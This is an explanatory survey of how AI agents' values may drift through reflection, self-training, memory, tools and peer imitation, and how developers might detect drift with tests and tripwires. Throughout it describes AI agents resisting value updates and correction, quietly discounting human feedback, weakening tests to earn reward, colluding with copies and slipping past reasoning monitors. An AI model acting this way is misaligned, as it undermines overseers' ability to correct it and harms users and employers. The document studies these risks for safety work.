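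### Agents with many values

Turner's agent has shards for diamonds, power, games and human approval, and no single utility function to protect. Its values could change when it reflects on them, even without an outside update. Nate Soares replied to Turner that the values that remain after this reflection depend heavily on how the agent happens to resolve its internal conflicts.

Soares took his examples from people. Most people care about others too much to kill a hundred thousand of them one by one, but someone might still drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this could decide to care about distant people too, or could decide that their reluctance to kill at close range was a quirk. Soares also described somebody who loves mocking the other side in an argument but feels slightly uneasy about it. The unease is much weaker than the enjoyment, yet it may be what survives when the person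 thinks it over. A strong diamond shard could lose out in the same way.

Soares also expected training to leave the agent with many values that only resemble the intended one, such as a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds. Turner agreed that this was one of his main worries, but thought fairly simple interventions might deal with it.

Turner's answer about reflection was the goal-preservation argument. If the diamond shard has the most influence when the agent considers settling on new values, it will oppose any settlement that leads to fewer diamonds. He accepted that a shard must be active while the agent reflects, as well as strong, but he didn't think this made the outcome unpredictable. He argued that an urge to mock people loses because it directly conflicts with kindness and empathy, whereas a wish for diamonds and a wish for staples mostly compete for materials.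 An agent with both wishes could use one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. In a December 2022 note added to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he said he wasn't trying to produce an agent that cares only about diamonds, which he considers extremely hard.

Turner's answer works if the diamond shard is in charge when the agent reflects, but Soares's doubts are largely about whether it would be. One reader of the exchange suggested that the shards closest to the agent's planning, such as curiosity or power-seeking, would have the advantage. The agent might come to plan around its other shards, as people plan around an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see some. Turner wanted more serious work on this, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. Without such a theory, Soares seems right that the outcome is hard to predict, though he hasn't shown that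 the diamond shard would lose.

It can be unclear what it would mean for an agent to protect many values at once. Suppose an agent has three equally strong shards that choose by majority among possible successors X, Y and Z. The diamond shard ranks them X, Y, Z, the power shard ranks them Y, Z, X, and the games shard ranks them Z, X, Y. Two shards prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whichever successor the agent picks, two of the three shards would have preferred another. Real shards might bargain or differ in strength, but then the result would depend on the bargaining as well as the values.

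Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, uses the term "alignment stability problem" for the broader risk that an AI might have the right values when its developers finish training it but lose them over years of learning. He accepts that a sufficiently intelligent, goal-directed agent will try to keep its goals, and expects this to work well if its values form one coherent whole. He is less confident about an agent that has to balance many goals, because reflection might reduce them to one. Learning could also change what the agent takes its goals to mean. Herd thinks Turner's argument may hold for sudden changes to the strongest value, but doesn't cover slow drift or the balance between values.

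Human behavior gives some evidence that many values can be fairly stable. Herd observes that most people who gain or lose a religion still want to help others, and mainly change their beliefs about how to do it. But people live only for decades and can't rewrite their brains. They also keep getting rewards, such as the pleasure of making someone happy, that may hold their values in place. An AI that learns for centuries and edits its own weights might have no similar rewards.

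### Language models without settled preferences

A language model has no written utility function, so researchers must infer its preferences from its choices. Those preferences can be less stable than the goal-preservation argument requires. Under pressure, the 2024 models that Arike and colleagues tested strayed from a goal given in their instructions, but such a goal may matter less to a model than the values it learned in training. Experiments have since found language models acting to preserve their existing values during training. The argument predicts this behaviour, but a model could defend one value in one kind of situation while its other values change easily.

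Omohundro would expect more capable systems to become more consistent. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles and never be satisfied. A self-improving agent has a reason to get rid of such preferences, because they waste its resources and let others exploit it. But to break the circle, it has to give up one of the three preferences, and the preferences themselves don't determine which one. An agent could therefore change its values while becoming consistent enough to protect them.

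### Losing the ability to learn from correction

An agent might also become harder to correct even if it doesn't object to correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that modifications which make an agent more useful can leave it less able to learn from the people who supervise it. They call this conflict the utility-learning tension. In their terms, an agent is "teachable" if it can still take in new human feedback and generalise from it after any series of modifications it's allowed to make.

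One way to describe an agent at any moment is by what it can represent, how it updates, how it decides which changes to accept, what it remembers, and what it treats as reward. Developers mostly try to control the memory and the reward. An agent that can change the other three could keep performing well while corrections affect it less and less.

One example is an agent that learns from both task reward and human correction, and finds that it scores better when it gives less weight to correction. If each round of self-modification halves this weight, then after ten rounds a correction has 1/1024 of its original effect. The developers can still send corrections, and the training program still runs. The agent might even pass all its usual tests, and only someone who tried to teach it something new would notice the problem.

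Another danger is that the agent becomes so flexible that it can satisfy its supervisors without learning the general lesson. CodeBot's developers might correct it 200 times for weakening tests. A model with a lot of spare capacity could treat each correction as an exception, behave perfectly in those 200 cases, and keep weakening tests everywhere else. Wang and colleagues warn that past some point more feedback may no longer correct such an agent.

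This can happen even if the agent is not trying to resist correction. But an agent that plans ahead might also weaken the influence of correction on purpose if it expects correction to lower its score. Omohundro's argument would then apply to how the agent learns as well as to its goal.

Wang and colleagues argue for a position that they say they haven't validated on deployed systems. Their small experiment on synthetic data is meant to illustrate how an agent's visible competence can stay nearly the same while corrections become less effective. There's better evidence that ordinary neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn from new experience, which is called loss of plasticity. The idea that agents would make this worse by choosing their own updates is still a guess, though a reasonable one. As a precaution, Wang and colleagues suggest reserving part of the network's capacity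 for future corrections, so that ordinary training for usefulness can't use it up.

### Guarding the wrong values

An agent that is good at protecting its values will protect bad ones just as well. Suppose John Wentworth's worry about Turner's story comes true, and the agent learns to value whatever looks like a diamond to a person. Without intervention, it will make 10 convincing pieces of glass. Its developers propose an update that would make it look for real diamonds instead, of which it would find 2. The update raises the total from 0 to 2 by the developers' standard but lowers it from 10 to 2 by the agent's. A realistic agent will therefore resist the update, using the same calculation that protected its values in the earlier example.

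Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers specify the utility function wrongly and later want to change it, the agent will resist. They also describe an agent whose developers intend its utility function to change as it learns what people want. A realistic agent of this kind judges the future by its current function, so it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Developers can avoid this by giving the agent a fixed goal, such as doing what people want, and having it learn only what that involves. New information would then help it achieve its goal. But the developers have to get the fixed goal right, because the agent will defend that too.

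An agent that valued being open to correction would have a reason to stay that way, so goal preservation could help its developers. Herd notes that this adds one more goal to balance against the others, which brings back the problem of keeping many values stable. The agent might also accept a correction because it expects the developers to shut it down otherwise, like the defeated military system that gives up some of its goals. It would then have a reason to look for a way to avoid the correction without being shut down.

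In September 2024 Herd added that developers would probably build AI that follows instructions before they built AI with good values of its own, because the first is easier. People could then watch for changes in what the AI wants and correct them, so its values wouldn't have to stay stable without help. He thinks this would solve the stability problem but create another severe one, because rival groups would each control an AI capable of improving itself.

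## How updates change values, and how much has been measured

People who watch an AI for changes in what it wants, as Herd proposes, need to know what could cause such changes and how quickly they might happen. Researchers have suggested several causes, and since 2025 they have run experiments on self-evolving agents, which are language-model agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow. The experiments show fairly convincingly that these agents can become less safe as they learn, but they are much weaker evidence that the agents' values change.

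### Reward for doing the job

Suppose CodeBot learns from the same rewards as Cursor's Tab model, 0.75 for an accepted edit and −0.25 for a rejected one. Users accept 70% of its honest repairs but 90% of its edits that weaken a test, because the result looks clean. An honest repair then earns 0.75 × 0.7 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average, and an edit that weakens a test earns 0.65. Training will favour edits that weaken tests, even though nobody asked for them.

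In the simplest model of this, a single weight sets the chance *p* that CodeBot takes the shortcut, and each update moves that weight by an amount proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) × (0.65 − 0.45).

When *p* is 1%, the updates are tiny because CodeBot rarely tries the shortcut and so is rarely rewarded for it, whereas at 50% they are about 25 times as large. The habit would grow slowly for a long time and then quickly, so a developer who checked only the early updates would see almost no change.

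*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) gives a similar example from customer service. An agent notices that customers who get refunds leave good ratings, and starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for one. It could learn this through its weights or through notes about past conversations.

Shao and colleagues hypothesize that safety training is easy to weaken because developers usually add it after the model has completed most of its training. They also hypothesize that repeated feedback strengthens a model's existing tendency to finish the task and please the user, until it neglects its safety rules.

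### Narrow lessons with wide effects

Training a model on one task can change how it behaves on others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated in 2025. They trained models on insecure code, and the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming.

In that experiment people deliberately chose the bad examples, but Shao and colleagues stress that a self-evolving agent's values can drift without anyone doing this. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which harmless training weakened a model's safety, and in which training a model to be more helpful made it worse at judging where private information belongs. So CodeBot could, for example, correctly learn that its users dislike being asked for confirmation, and then stop asking even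 when confirmation matters.

### Drives that every task rewards

Turner's diamond agent also came to seek power, because resources helped with most of its tasks. The same could happen to any agent that does many kinds of work. Suppose that gathering extra resources helps in 900 of an agent's 1,000 tasks, while being honest with the user affects the reward in only 50. If each success strengthens the relevant tendency by the same amount, the agent's tendency to gather resources gets 18 times as much reinforcement as its honesty.

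Real training is more complicated than adding up successes. Once a tendency reliably succeeds, further success changes the agent little, so the gap might stop growing. None of the experiments on self-evolving agents described below measured whether the agents seek more resources as they learn, so for now this mechanism is supported only by argument.

### Copies that learn from one another

An agent can pick up a habit that another agent discovered. If many copies of CodeBot share one memory and one copy records that users like weakened tests, that note will reach all the others. Agents can also imitate their peers.

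Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, study imitation with a game in which eight agents each decide whether to collude. Collusion pays only if enough of them join in. In one example, each successful colluder's capital grows by a factor of 1.2, each failed colluder's shrinks by a factor of 0.8, and anyone who stays out keeps what they have. If *q* is the chance of success, colluding pays on average when

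1.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) > 1,

which means when *q* is above one half.

If success takes four colluders, an agent that joins needs at least three of the other seven to collude. If each of those seven colludes independently with the same probability, the agent's chance of success passes one half when that probability reaches about 36%. This tipping point is about 9% if success takes only two colluders, and about 91% if it takes all eight. Below the tipping point, colluders mostly lose and the habit should die out, while above it, each success gives the others a reason to join. One lucky round that everybody can see might push a group past the tipping point.

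### What survives a long line of successors

An advanced agent might also build its own replacement. *Value drift threat models* (Baker, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI with a thousand shards, one of which happens to care about people in exactly the right way. Its designers might feel they had partly solved the alignment problem. But training has also given the AI strong habits of building tools and thinking about its own thinking, so it eventually builds a successor. The successor has a different thousand shards and builds a successor of its own.

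Some traits last across generations because they are useful whatever else an agent wants, so each successor learns them again. Baker names tool-building, power-seeking and increasing one's own intelligence. Care for people is not useful to every agent in this way. Each successor has its own idea of what caring for people means, and once the successors are powerful enough, nothing outside them can reliably correct that idea. If each successor has a 95% chance of keeping the original kind of care, the chance that it lasts through 50 of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

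The agent could lose values in other ways while it designs a successor. The shards active during careful design work may not be the ones that govern its everyday choices. Baker compares this to people who care about fun but leave it out when they write moral philosophy. A few very strong shards might also control the whole design, so that the others have no influence on it. And some of the agent's values may depend on its present way of thinking, so it could lose them just by becoming much cleverer.

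Omohundro would expect the agent to notice the change in its values and stop it. Baker accepts that it might, but thinks it might also take the change for moral progress, like people's turn against slavery, or be unable to stop, like an addict. (An agent might also reduce its many values to a few tidy principles, though it's debatable whether that would be drift.) Baker admits that these particular failures may never happen. The experiments so far follow agents through their own updates and don't let them design successors with different values, so they can't settle the matter.

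### Models that train themselves

Only Shao and colleagues measured what happens when agents change their own weights. They tested models before and after several kinds of self-training. In one, called Absolute Zero, a model writes coding puzzles and tries to solve them. It earns one reward when a computer confirms its answer and another for writing puzzles it can learn from. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 or 14 billion weights, had trained this way. A Llama model with 70 billion weights had instead trained on planning tasks in computer-generated environments.

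All five models became less safe. The tests for the Qwen models included 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and, for the two coding models, 160 requests for malicious programs. To track the decline, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on two 7-billion-weight models for 200 training steps and repeated the HarmBench test every ten steps. The share of safe answers trended downward. Safety fell even when the puzzles a model wrote for itself contained nothing explicitly harmful.

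They also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks that get harder as it improves. After training, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided. On 140 simulated tasks, the trained agent formed unsafe intentions more often than the original in most categories of risk.

Shao and colleagues partly repaired the damage by giving one of the 7-billion-weight models a short course of safety training after its self-training. Its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. They tried this on only one model, and a longer or better course might do more.

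These results are good evidence that self-training can gradually make models less safe. But the models are small by current standards, and two of the four Qwen models were "base" versions, which haven't been trained to be assistants. It's unclear how much safety training those two had in the first place. A base model may also give more harmful answers after self-training partly because it has become better at answering.

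### Notes from harmless work

The other experiments do not change the weights. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that did harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and saved short lessons about what had worked. For each new task, the agent looked up the three most relevant lessons and added them to its prompt. Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents harmful tasks and counted how often the agents carried them out.

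An agent might behave differently just because its prompt is longer. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with equally long but uninformative additions to the agent's instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that the agents carried out when they added lessons to memory as they worked.

| Model | Web: before | Web: with lessons | Web: longer instructions | Household: before | Household: with lessons | Household: longer instructions |
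|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Every model did worse with the lessons, and longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the lessons seems to be responsible. Some differences are small. For Qwen3-235B in the household, the lessons raised the figure by 2.6 points and the longer instructions lowered it by the same amount. But when the agents used a fixed set of lessons, all seven models still got worse on all three tests, by about 2 to 14 points.

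Zhao and colleagues tested the household agents every 20 steps and found that unsafe behaviour rose sharply at first, then levelled off. No model recovered its original level of safety, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. Giving the agent more lessons at once also made it less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

Zhao and colleagues read through the cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The lessons usually covered how to get something done, such as lighting a flame or putting one object inside another, but not when to hold back. Sometimes, though, the agent's earlier response had been safe only because it failed to write its answer in the required format, and the lessons made it more competent by teaching it the format. This explained 5% of GPT-4o's safe-to-unsafe changes on the web tasks and 38.9% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's on the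 household tasks.

Memory can also make an agent more cautious. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-4o learn from 50 harmful tasks as well as harmless ones, lessons about refusing greatly slowed the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the memory also held lessons from harmful tasks the agent had carried out. But the agent also completed fewer of the harmless tasks. Refusing too much is another change that developers wouldn't want, and a test that only counted harmful actions wouldn't detect it.

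### One good rating

Shao and colleagues found a much larger effect of memory in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent went through three rounds of practice on 50 software problems and wrote down strategies that worked. With those strategies in its prompt, the share of malicious code requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the other quarter of cases it neither refused nor fully succeeded, so the refusal rate alone overstates how dangerous the agent was.

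Shao and colleagues undid some of the damage by telling the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it had to decide for itself. Refusals rose to 66.9%, and fulfilled requests fell to 13.1%.

The same researchers also tested how memory affects agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote 40 cases, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one case, a medical agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro had done well by reassuring people, and it then suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5, copied a successful but harmful habit in more than 60% of cases when given the history, and in none without it. GPT-5 was consistently the safest of the seven models tested. The reminder to treat memories as reference lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

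People wrote these histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the high rates show what a bad memory can do but not how often an agent would acquire one. In a longer simulation, Shao and colleagues let the memory grow by itself. A customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety changed little until round 60, then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings.

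The refund agent is probably the closest these experiments come to value drift. It kept its skills and adopted a new policy that served its ratings at its employer's expense. But this was one agent in one kind of job, with ten questions per test. Nobody checked whether it had become more generous, or keener on ratings, in any other setting.

### Tools and workflows

An agent can become less safe even if its underlying model doesn't change. Shao and colleagues had a program spend 20 rounds improving the workflow around Qwen2.5-72B, measuring success on ordinary coding problems. The program settled on a workflow that asked the model for three solutions and chose among them. The system's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one. Telling that step to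 consider safety raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so it would be odd to say that its values had drifted, although the system as a whole became more dangerous.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents write insecure tools and later reuse them. Eight models did so in 65.5% of cases on average. When the researchers offered agents public software containing hidden malicious code, the most careful model rejected only 7.28% of it. An instruction to check for safety first raised that to 69.0%. These failures matter for security, but there was no earlier, safer version of the agents to compare them with, so the results show carelessness rather than a change in their values.

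Das and colleagues tested changes to tools alongside other kinds of update. Their agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. After feedback on a task, an assistant could rewrite its standing instructions, its procedures for handling memory, or its tools. For example, an assistant might learn to gather the user's calendar, emails and insurance details before a medical appointment. The user would be pleased, but if the assistant made this a rule for every request, it might later send the same records to the user's employer.

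Das and colleagues built 48 sequences of such tasks and ran them on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In each sequence, an assistant worked through five tasks from which it could learn, followed by five safety tests with learning switched off. Over 720 tests, learning raised the rate of completed tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%. But the assistants that had learned failed 316 of the tests (43.9%) on safety, while those that hadn't learned failed none.

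Das and colleagues chose tests that the original assistant passed, then rewrote them up to five times to find versions that it would pass and the changed assistant would fail. This selection exaggerates the difference between the two, so a fairer comparison includes every version they tried. The changed assistants failed 1,105 of these 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the originals failed 833 (24.3%). Only the changed assistant failed in 514 cases, and only the original failed in 242. Learning therefore seems to have made some responses safer and a larger number less safe. Even this comparison probably overstates the usual risk, because Das and colleagues were looking for failures. They say that the cases they found may not be representative.

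Assistants that could change their tools failed most often, in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for those that rewrote their instructions and 37.1% for those that changed how they used memory. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. The failures included privacy breaches and skipped confirmations, but also invented facts, which are hard to interpret as a change in values. Another weakness is that Kimi K2.5 judged all the results, including its own.

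Das and colleagues used a monitor that reads an assistant's reasoning to catch unsafe answers. It looked for risks that the assistant had noticed or created but not dealt with. In a test on Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that came from tools, because an assistant's reasoning can be harmless even when the tool it is using leaks data. The monitor also needs reasoning that people can read, and Grok 4.3's is encrypted.

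### Agents that edit their stated values

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, came closer to studying values directly. They gave Claude Opus 5 a short written statement of values to read at the start of every coding session. Agents given "openness" were to prefer bold changes, and those given "conservation" were to reuse proven approaches. Other agents received statements about achievement or concern for others, or no values. Each agent spent up to 15 sessions improving a program, and the model's weights never changed.

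On a programming contest problem about drawing a polygon, every agent given a statement of openness values switched to a more flexible method of searching for shapes, while every agent given a statement of conservation values kept to a simpler method based on columns. In these main runs, Liang and colleagues restored the original statement before each session. They then repeated the polygon problem, with ten runs for each starting statement, and let the agents rewrite their values as they worked.

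The agents' results became more alike. The average score fell from 571,927 to 557,242 for agents that started with openness, and rose from 511,544 to 536,851 for those that started with conservation. The gap between these groups, the best and worst, shrank by about two-thirds. The other groups' scores didn't change detectably. Agents that started with openness still scored highest and those that started with conservation lowest, so the starting values kept some influence.

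On a preliminary reading, most of the rewritten statements were several times their original length and very specific to the task. This suggests that an agent working towards a score may turn general principles into advice about that task. Even excellent advice of this kind wouldn't guide the agent's choices elsewhere, the way values are supposed to.

The experiment shows that an agent with permission to edit its stated values will change them a lot within 15 sessions, even when nobody is trying to corrupt it. It can't show whether the agents became less safe or less honest, because Liang and colleagues measured only scores on this variant, kept a separate set of safety rules fixed, and didn't test the rewritten statements on any other task. "Openness" here is also closer to a working style than to a moral value.

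### Drift within one context

Models can also change their behaviour over a single long interaction, as Arike and colleagues found with simulated stock traders. Han and colleagues mostly studied this kind of change in their rounds of "self-evolution". They trained some models beforehand to behave in a certain way, but during the experiment they only added the record of earlier rounds to the prompt.

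In an experiment by Han and colleagues, models could solve maths problems by themselves, with a penalty of 0.2 points, or use a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raised the expected score only if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one. The researchers gave the models more and more easy problems and then tested them on hard ones.

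After five rounds, a small Qwen3 model used the tool on 24.8% of hard problems, down from 45.2%. Tool use fell further in versions that Han and colleagues had trained to use the tool, from 59.2% to 28.7% with one training method and from 57.3% to 17.2% with another. Those versions also ended up slightly less accurate than the version without this training. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%. The models had learned to use the tool less on easy problems, which was sensible, but did the same on hard ones. This is a mistake about when a tool is useful and doesn't appear to reflect a new value.

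The collusion game gives better evidence that a group can shift together. Eight copies of a small Qwen3 model played three rounds, and each saw what all the others had done. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion lowered the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% or 35.7%, depending on the method. Collusion then spread again. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second, and all eight in the third.

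When collusion needed six or eight agents to succeed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero by the last round. The agents therefore learned to return towards their trained behaviour when breaking the rule wasn't rewarded. The effects of training also lasted in a bargaining experiment, where some agents had to argue for a higher value and others for a lower one. Over six rounds, the specially trained model kept to its assigned side at a steady rate, while its untrained counterpart and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly gave way. These results suggest that alignment depends a lot on what the environment rewards, although Han and colleagues describe it as fragile.

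Drift of this kind ends with the session unless something saves it. It is otherwise much like memory-based learning, because in both cases an unchanged model reads text about its past. The practical difference is whether the model will read the same text again in later sessions.

### Forgotten rules or new aims?

Most of these experiments count refusals or broken rules. A model that refuses to write malware follows a rule its developers trained into it. It might stop refusing because it has forgotten the rule, because its notes distract it, or because it now pursues something the rule forbids. Any of these would lower its refusal rate, but only the last is clearly a new aim.

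Distraction best explains the results of the memory experiments. The model's weights still contain whatever it learned about refusing, and a reminder to think for itself brought some of the refusals back. The content of the notes also matters less than it would if the agent had acquired a harmful goal. Zhao and colleagues' agents had read how to do household chores, which is unlikely to have made them want to cause fires.

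Forgetting is the more likely explanation for the changes in the models that trained themselves. Shao and colleagues describe SEAgent's change as "catastrophic forgetting" of its awareness of risk. An agent that has forgotten what a phishing site looks like may click on one even if its goals haven't changed. But forgetting could still change its values, because caution depends partly on what an agent is willing to risk. If CodeBot loses its reluctance to delete a user's files, the cause matters little to the user.

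Evidence of a new aim would have to show that an agent pursues something, not just that it fails to avoid something. Researchers could save a checkpoint of CodeBot every week while it learns on the job, then give each one broken programs in languages it hasn't worked in since release. They would first tell each checkpoint exactly what to repair, to check that it still could. Then they would make the request in ordinary words and see whether it repaired the code or weakened the test. Finally, they would tell it that nobody would rate the result. If later checkpoints weakened the test more often in all of these languages, and kept doing so when it no longer earned them anything, this would be much better evidence of drift than a fall in refusals.

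None of the studies did this with an agent whose weights were changing. The agents that changed their weights had at most 70 billion parameters, and the larger commercial models changed only their notes, instructions or tools. The values of stronger models might drift less. But Shao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was the least easily misled by its memory and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most, so general ability doesn't seem to be enough.

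Even a better test wouldn't settle every case. Customers like the refund agent's new behavior, but its employer presumably doesn't. The agent's original values may not have covered unrequested refunds, so comparing it with the old version could show that it had changed without showing that it had changed for the worse.

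## Deciding which changes count as drift

The customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds had clearly changed, but its employer might not have noticed until money ran short. A tripwire, which triggers a fixed response when a measurement crosses a threshold, could have warned the employer earlier. To build one, developers have to choose what to measure, which reference version to compare the agent with, and how large a change triggers the response.

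### What to measure

The distance the weights have moved is the easiest quantity to calculate, but it's a poor guide to changes in values. GPT-6 Astra made a small model much better at maths with only a tiny edit, so an equally small edit could presumably change a model's values a lot too.

A better measure is the share of test scenarios in which the agent acts on the wanted value. CodeBot's developers could write 1,000 scenarios in which doing the right thing takes longer than doing the wrong one, and count how often CodeBot does the right thing. They would also have to check that CodeBot is still able to do the right thing, so that they don't mistake a lost skill for drift, and look at why it chose differently. If CodeBot deletes a test because it has learned that the company dropped the feature, only its beliefs have changed, not its values.

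An average score can hide the loss of a whole value. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 scenarios test whether CodeBot deletes a user's files without asking, and it goes from never doing this to always doing it. Its overall score falls by only 2 points. Scoring each value separately would reveal the problem, but every extra score adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent scores and a 1% false-alarm rate on each, a harmless update would set off at least one alarm about 18% of the time.

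### Which version to compare with

Suppose an agent acts on the intended value in 98% of test scenarios at release, and each update lowers that score by half a percentage point. (This rate is invented, since no experiment has established one for values.) Its developers set an alarm to sound if the score falls more than 1 point below the previous version's. After 60 updates the score is 68%, but the alarm has never sounded because each drop was too small to trigger it.

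An alarm for a fall of more than 3 points from the original version would sound at update 7, when the score reaches 94.5%.

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US regulator, the FDA, proposed letting manufacturers update diagnostic software under rules agreed in advance. Their simulations scored the software separately on catching illness and on clearing healthy patients. A new version was acceptable if at least one score was better than the reference version's and neither was more than 5 points worse.

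Feng and colleagues then simulated a manufacturer whose proposals each lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the two scores switching roles each time. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two consecutive proposals lowered both scores by 1.25 points. When the approval rule compared proposals only with the latest approved version, the software got steadily worse.

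Comparing proposals only with the first version can also fail. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The rule that compared them only with the first version did about as badly as approving everything, because a version could lose most of the earlier gains and still be better than the first.

Feng and colleagues address this by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. Each of the proposal's scores can be no more than 5 points below the best earlier score, so small losses can't add up. This works well for accuracy, where higher is always better, but it could cause trouble with a value such as caution. If an approved version of CodeBot refused reasonable requests, its high caution score would become the standard for every later version.

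Losses might also stop adding up if something repairs them. Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, argues that total drift stays under a fixed ceiling as long as repair between changes outpaces the damage from the next change. Suppose a little extra safety training between updates recovers 10% of whatever the agent has lost so far. If each update does half a point of new damage, the loss levels off at 5 points, where the 10% recovered equals the new damage. The score would settle near 93% and never reach 68%. Goertzel has worked out the theory for his own AI architecture, but he says the experiments are still to come.

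### The cost of testing often

So far the example has assumed that developers know the agent's true score. In practice they estimate it from a sample of scenarios. If they run each version on 400 fresh scenarios, a version whose true score is still 98% will score more than 1 point below an equally good earlier version about one time in eight by chance. A 3-point threshold reduces these false alarms to about one in a thousand, but it would miss a real fall of 3 points roughly half the time.

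Even a rare false alarm becomes likely if developers test often enough. With a 1% false-alarm rate per update and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless updates is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, 100 updates take about three weeks. If every alarm triggers a rollback, the company will soon discard a good update because of a false alarm. If people investigate each alarm first, they may get used to finding nothing wrong.

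The developers could lower the false-alarm rate to 0.05% per update, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in 100 updates below 5%. But then either the alarm would go off only after a bigger fall, or they would have to run many more scenarios.

### Replaying old cases

A regression guard is a program that reruns old cases to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built one in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* for agents that write rules for themselves after a failure while their weights stay the same. Such a rule might be to check a file's location before deleting anything.

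When a session went wrong, the system could store it along with the agent's scores, from 0 to 1, on measures such as task completion and correct use of tools. Where replay was possible, the system then tested each proposed rule on up to five stored sessions. To pass, a rule had to raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions it was meant to fix, without lowering any score in any of the tested sessions by 0.05 or more. In a broader check, the system replayed every stored session with all current rules in force.

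Both checks compare the agent's current scores with those recorded when the system stored the session, so small losses can't add up undetected, as they did in the bio-creep simulation. Within the stored sessions, the broader check flags any score that has fallen by 0.05 or more, however many rules contributed to the fall.

Across 16 runs, the replay test rejected 383 rules. Of these, 211 fixed the failure that had prompted them but made something else worse, so a test of only the original failure would have accepted them. This is good evidence that an agent's own fixes often have side effects. Tayebati and colleagues didn't compare their agents with the same kind of agent adopting its rules immediately, so the results don't show how much the test improves an agent.

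The guard also missed a decline during the study. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna began with a small lead over an otherwise identical agent that wrote no rules. By the last quarter of its tasks, it had fallen behind, and its collection had grown from 13 rules to 70. Every rule had passed its own test. The decline consisted of small losses across many tasks, and the guard only checks for drops of 0.05 in stored sessions. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules conflicted or that the growing collection distracted the model, but they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

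They also assume that the agent isn't trying to beat the guard and can't edit the scores or the stored sessions. Above all, they say their measures cover how reliably the agent does its tasks, so passing the guard doesn't show that the agent's values are intact. If CodeBot started leaving weakened tests out of its summaries, its completion scores might well go up. Developers could add a score for honesty, but the guard would still protect honesty only in the situations they had stored.

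### Certificates that survive constant checking

With only five replays, chance can strongly affect the result. Ordinary statistical tests limit the risk of mistaking chance for a real change, but only if testers fix the number of examples in advance. The tests become unreliable if someone keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good. An anytime-valid test stays reliable however often people check.

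*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses such tests to decide when a self-improving system may adopt an update. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Wu and colleagues require strong evidence instead of a proof. Their system keeps its current version unless the evidence favours the new one, which reverses the burden of proof in a tripwire.

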